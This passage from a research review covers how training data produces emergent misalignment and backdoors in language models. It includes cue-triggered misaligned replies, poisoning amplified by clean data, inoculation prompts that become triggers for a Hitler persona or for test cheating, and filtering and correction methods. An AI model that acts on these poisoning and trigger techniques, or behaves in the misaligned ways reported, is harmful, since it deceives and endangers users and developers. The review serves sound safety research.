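| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with the coding format | GPT-4.1, with the coding format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
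| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the format, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate stayed at or below about 2 per cent for every mix up to 90 per cent insecure code. Some misalignment remained with the format even when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code.

The mixture policy helps to explain this, because its weights differ from state to state. Bad examples made up 20 per cent of this dataset, but they included all of the code and none of the chat. An ordinary question in the coding format therefore resembled the bad examples. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure and secure code for the same sort of request, so their model could not learn to tell bad examples from good ones by the type of request. That may be why their model misbehaved on ordinary questions and this one did not.

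The cue that triggers misaligned replies can be quite subtle. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. When responding to someone bored on a fishing trip, the model gave misaligned replies 8.7 per cent of the time, but it gave none to someone bored on a road trip.

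### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data to planted text can make the attack work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. They then fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction. This copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

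With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were poisoned.

A hidden signal of this kind passes only between models that share the same starting weights, but the strengthening effect is more general. In another test, the training data paired 600 requests from a user named Michael with archaic bird names. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, paired with modern bird names, raised the share of Qwen's replies to Michael that were in a 19th-century style from 8.1 to 71.9 per cent.

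Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to the task and ignore the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The model predicts that the copy will show this fraction of the trait:

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

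Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean ones match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 per cent when 100,000 closely matched clean ones are added. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the good fit is not independent evidence. The formula also fails to predict that enough poisoned examples can work without clean ones, as 50,000 poisoned lists did with another small model, Gemma-3-4b.

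The contamination fraction is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous planted text is. It took about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones (0.5%) to affect Qwen. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean text. A developer who tested the 5,000 German-derived lists by training a model on them alone could easily judge them harmless.

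### Removing the worst examples

Some bad examples do more harm than others, so the benefit of filtering depends on which ones it removes. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence on misalignment in a set of bad career advice, then retrained OLMo without a fifth of the examples. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45 to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. Even with the best of these filters, the model remained badly misaligned because the remaining examples were also bad advice.

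Another experiment used a dataset of half good and half bad examples. A classifier for harmful text separated the two halves almost perfectly, and did so better than influence scores. Filtering by influence still reduced misalignment at least as well as filtering with the classifier, which suggests that the most obviously harmful answers are not always the ones that cause misalignment. The influence scores worked best on the model they were computed from, so a dataset filtered for one model may need to be filtered again for another.

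*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests filtering on real chat data instead of deliberately bad examples. Its method predicts which kinds of misbehaviour a dataset will cause and removes the examples responsible. On a multiple-choice test, fine-tuning on the filtered data added the least misalignment for three of four models. On the fourth, Qwen3.5-9B, the method tied with an ordinary classifier.

An imperfect filter can leave enough bad data to misalign a model. If a quarter of the answers are bad and a filter removes 80 per cent of those and no good ones, about 6 per cent of what remains is bad. Dubiński and colleagues found that when 5 per cent of the training data was bad, models were misaligned in the presence of a cue.

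### Marking the bad examples

Someone who knows which answers are bad can also keep them in the training data and label them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) puts a marker for good or bad text in front of each sentence or line, based on a score. When people use the model, it generates text after the "good" marker. The marker becomes part of the state, so the model no longer learns its action in the same state from both good and bad text. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this method effective but notes that few researchers have studied how it scales to larger models.

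*Inoculation prompting* does something similar with plain-language instructions. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths data that was half Spanish and half French, putting an instruction to speak Spanish before the Spanish examples only. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in French. They also trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, putting an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant before every example. This greatly reduced misalignment on unrelated questions, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

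Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. The instruction has to describe the problem. One that mentioned writing code, but not flaws in it, did not help. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, add that an instruction protects better if it strongly produces the bad behaviour before fine-tuning.

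The method can work even when the people using it don't know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues used a dataset of 6,000 insecure answers with a trigger and 6,000 secure answers without it. To every example, they added an instruction to misbehave only when an unusual token appears. This largely disabled the backdoor, though they still had to know that one might exist.

An instruction used during training to inoculate a model against bad examples can become a trigger for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. With inoculation, training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and seven of ten runs produced a model that called itself Hitler at most 1 per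 cent of the time when given no instruction. Restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100 per cent. In some models, the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the persona back.

Clean data can also strengthen this kind of trigger. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on inoculated examples of cheating on tests, 6.7 per cent of its replies under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When they replaced 80 per cent of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed below 5 per cent. Anyone who marks bad examples should therefore test the finished model both with the mark and with prompts that resemble it.

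### Failed runs by language agents

Language models also work as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, and their training data often includes failed attempts. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) describes two common approaches: filtering out runs with low rewards, or keeping them with a negative label in the prompt. The label applies to the whole run, including the steps that were correct.

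*LEAF* (2026) found little or no benefit from adding outcome labels to the instructions given to robot models, and *Failing Forward* (2026) found that this worked less well than modelling successes and failures separately. These models output movements, so the results may not carry over to agents that write text.

*AgentHER* (2026) turns failed runs into correct demonstrations by giving each one a new goal that it did achieve. For example, if an agent told to book the cheapest train books the fastest one instead, the run becomes an example of booking the fastest train. The method keeps a run only if its record supports every fact in the new goal and two language models judge that the run achieved that goal. If both models miss an error, the relabelled run is still a bad demonstration.

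Another option is to train on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the successful one relative to the failed one. Practitioners often combine this with ordinary fine-tuning on the successes. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) analyses when the combination beats fine-tuning alone, and finds that the best form of the comparison depends on how well the original model's preferences match the rewards.

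### Correcting the model afterwards

Fine-tuning on good data can quickly undo most emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1 per cent of its replies were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent, which fits the idea that training on insecure code had strengthened a general character and not only a habit of writing bad code. But the model corrected with secure code was less likely to keep writing insecure code than the one corrected with health advice, so examples from the original field seem to repair more.

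*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that correction brings misalignment close to zero in most cases, whichever task caused it.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the cue still worked after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. GPT-4o looked aligned on ordinary questions, but 0.41 per cent of its replies in the coding format were misaligned. That rate is far lower than the rates for mixed data, but it is easy to miss. To rule it out with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need about 730 replies in the coding format, all of them aligned.

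### Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning

In October 2025, Patel, Bou and colleagues introduced failure-aware IRL for language models in another paper called *Learning from Failures*. Its "failures" are examples that a learned reward model classifies wrongly or by only a narrow margin, rather than failed demonstrations.

The aim is to recover the reward that somebody used to train a model. For each prompt, Patel and colleagues take one reply from before that training and one from after it, and assume that the later reply, o⁺, is better than the earlier one, o⁻. The reward model R should therefore make the margin

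Δ = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)

positive. A pair counts as a failure when Δ falls below a threshold. The method then adds a separate correction to the reward for these pairs and demands a clearer preference on them. Each extra demand excludes some rewards that fit the easy pairs equally well, which reduces the usual ambiguity of IRL.

The method was tested on models trained to avoid toxic language. Retraining an original model with the recovered reward lowered its toxicity rate to about 6 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent for the true reward. The models were tiny by current standards, with 135 to 410 million parameters.

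The results also depend on how the method identifies failures. When it used only the margins, the reward it learned was best at separating good replies from bad but matched the true reward's scores less closely than standard IRL did. A version that also used toxicity labels matched those scores most closely.

Failure-aware IRL could make bad data more harmful. If the two replies in a pair are labelled the wrong way round, a good reward model will rank them in the opposite order to the label, and the method will treat the mismatch as a mistake to correct. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be noisy and that margins can make ambiguous pairs look like errors. If a dataset might contain reversed pairs, someone would need to check the flagged examples before giving them more weight.
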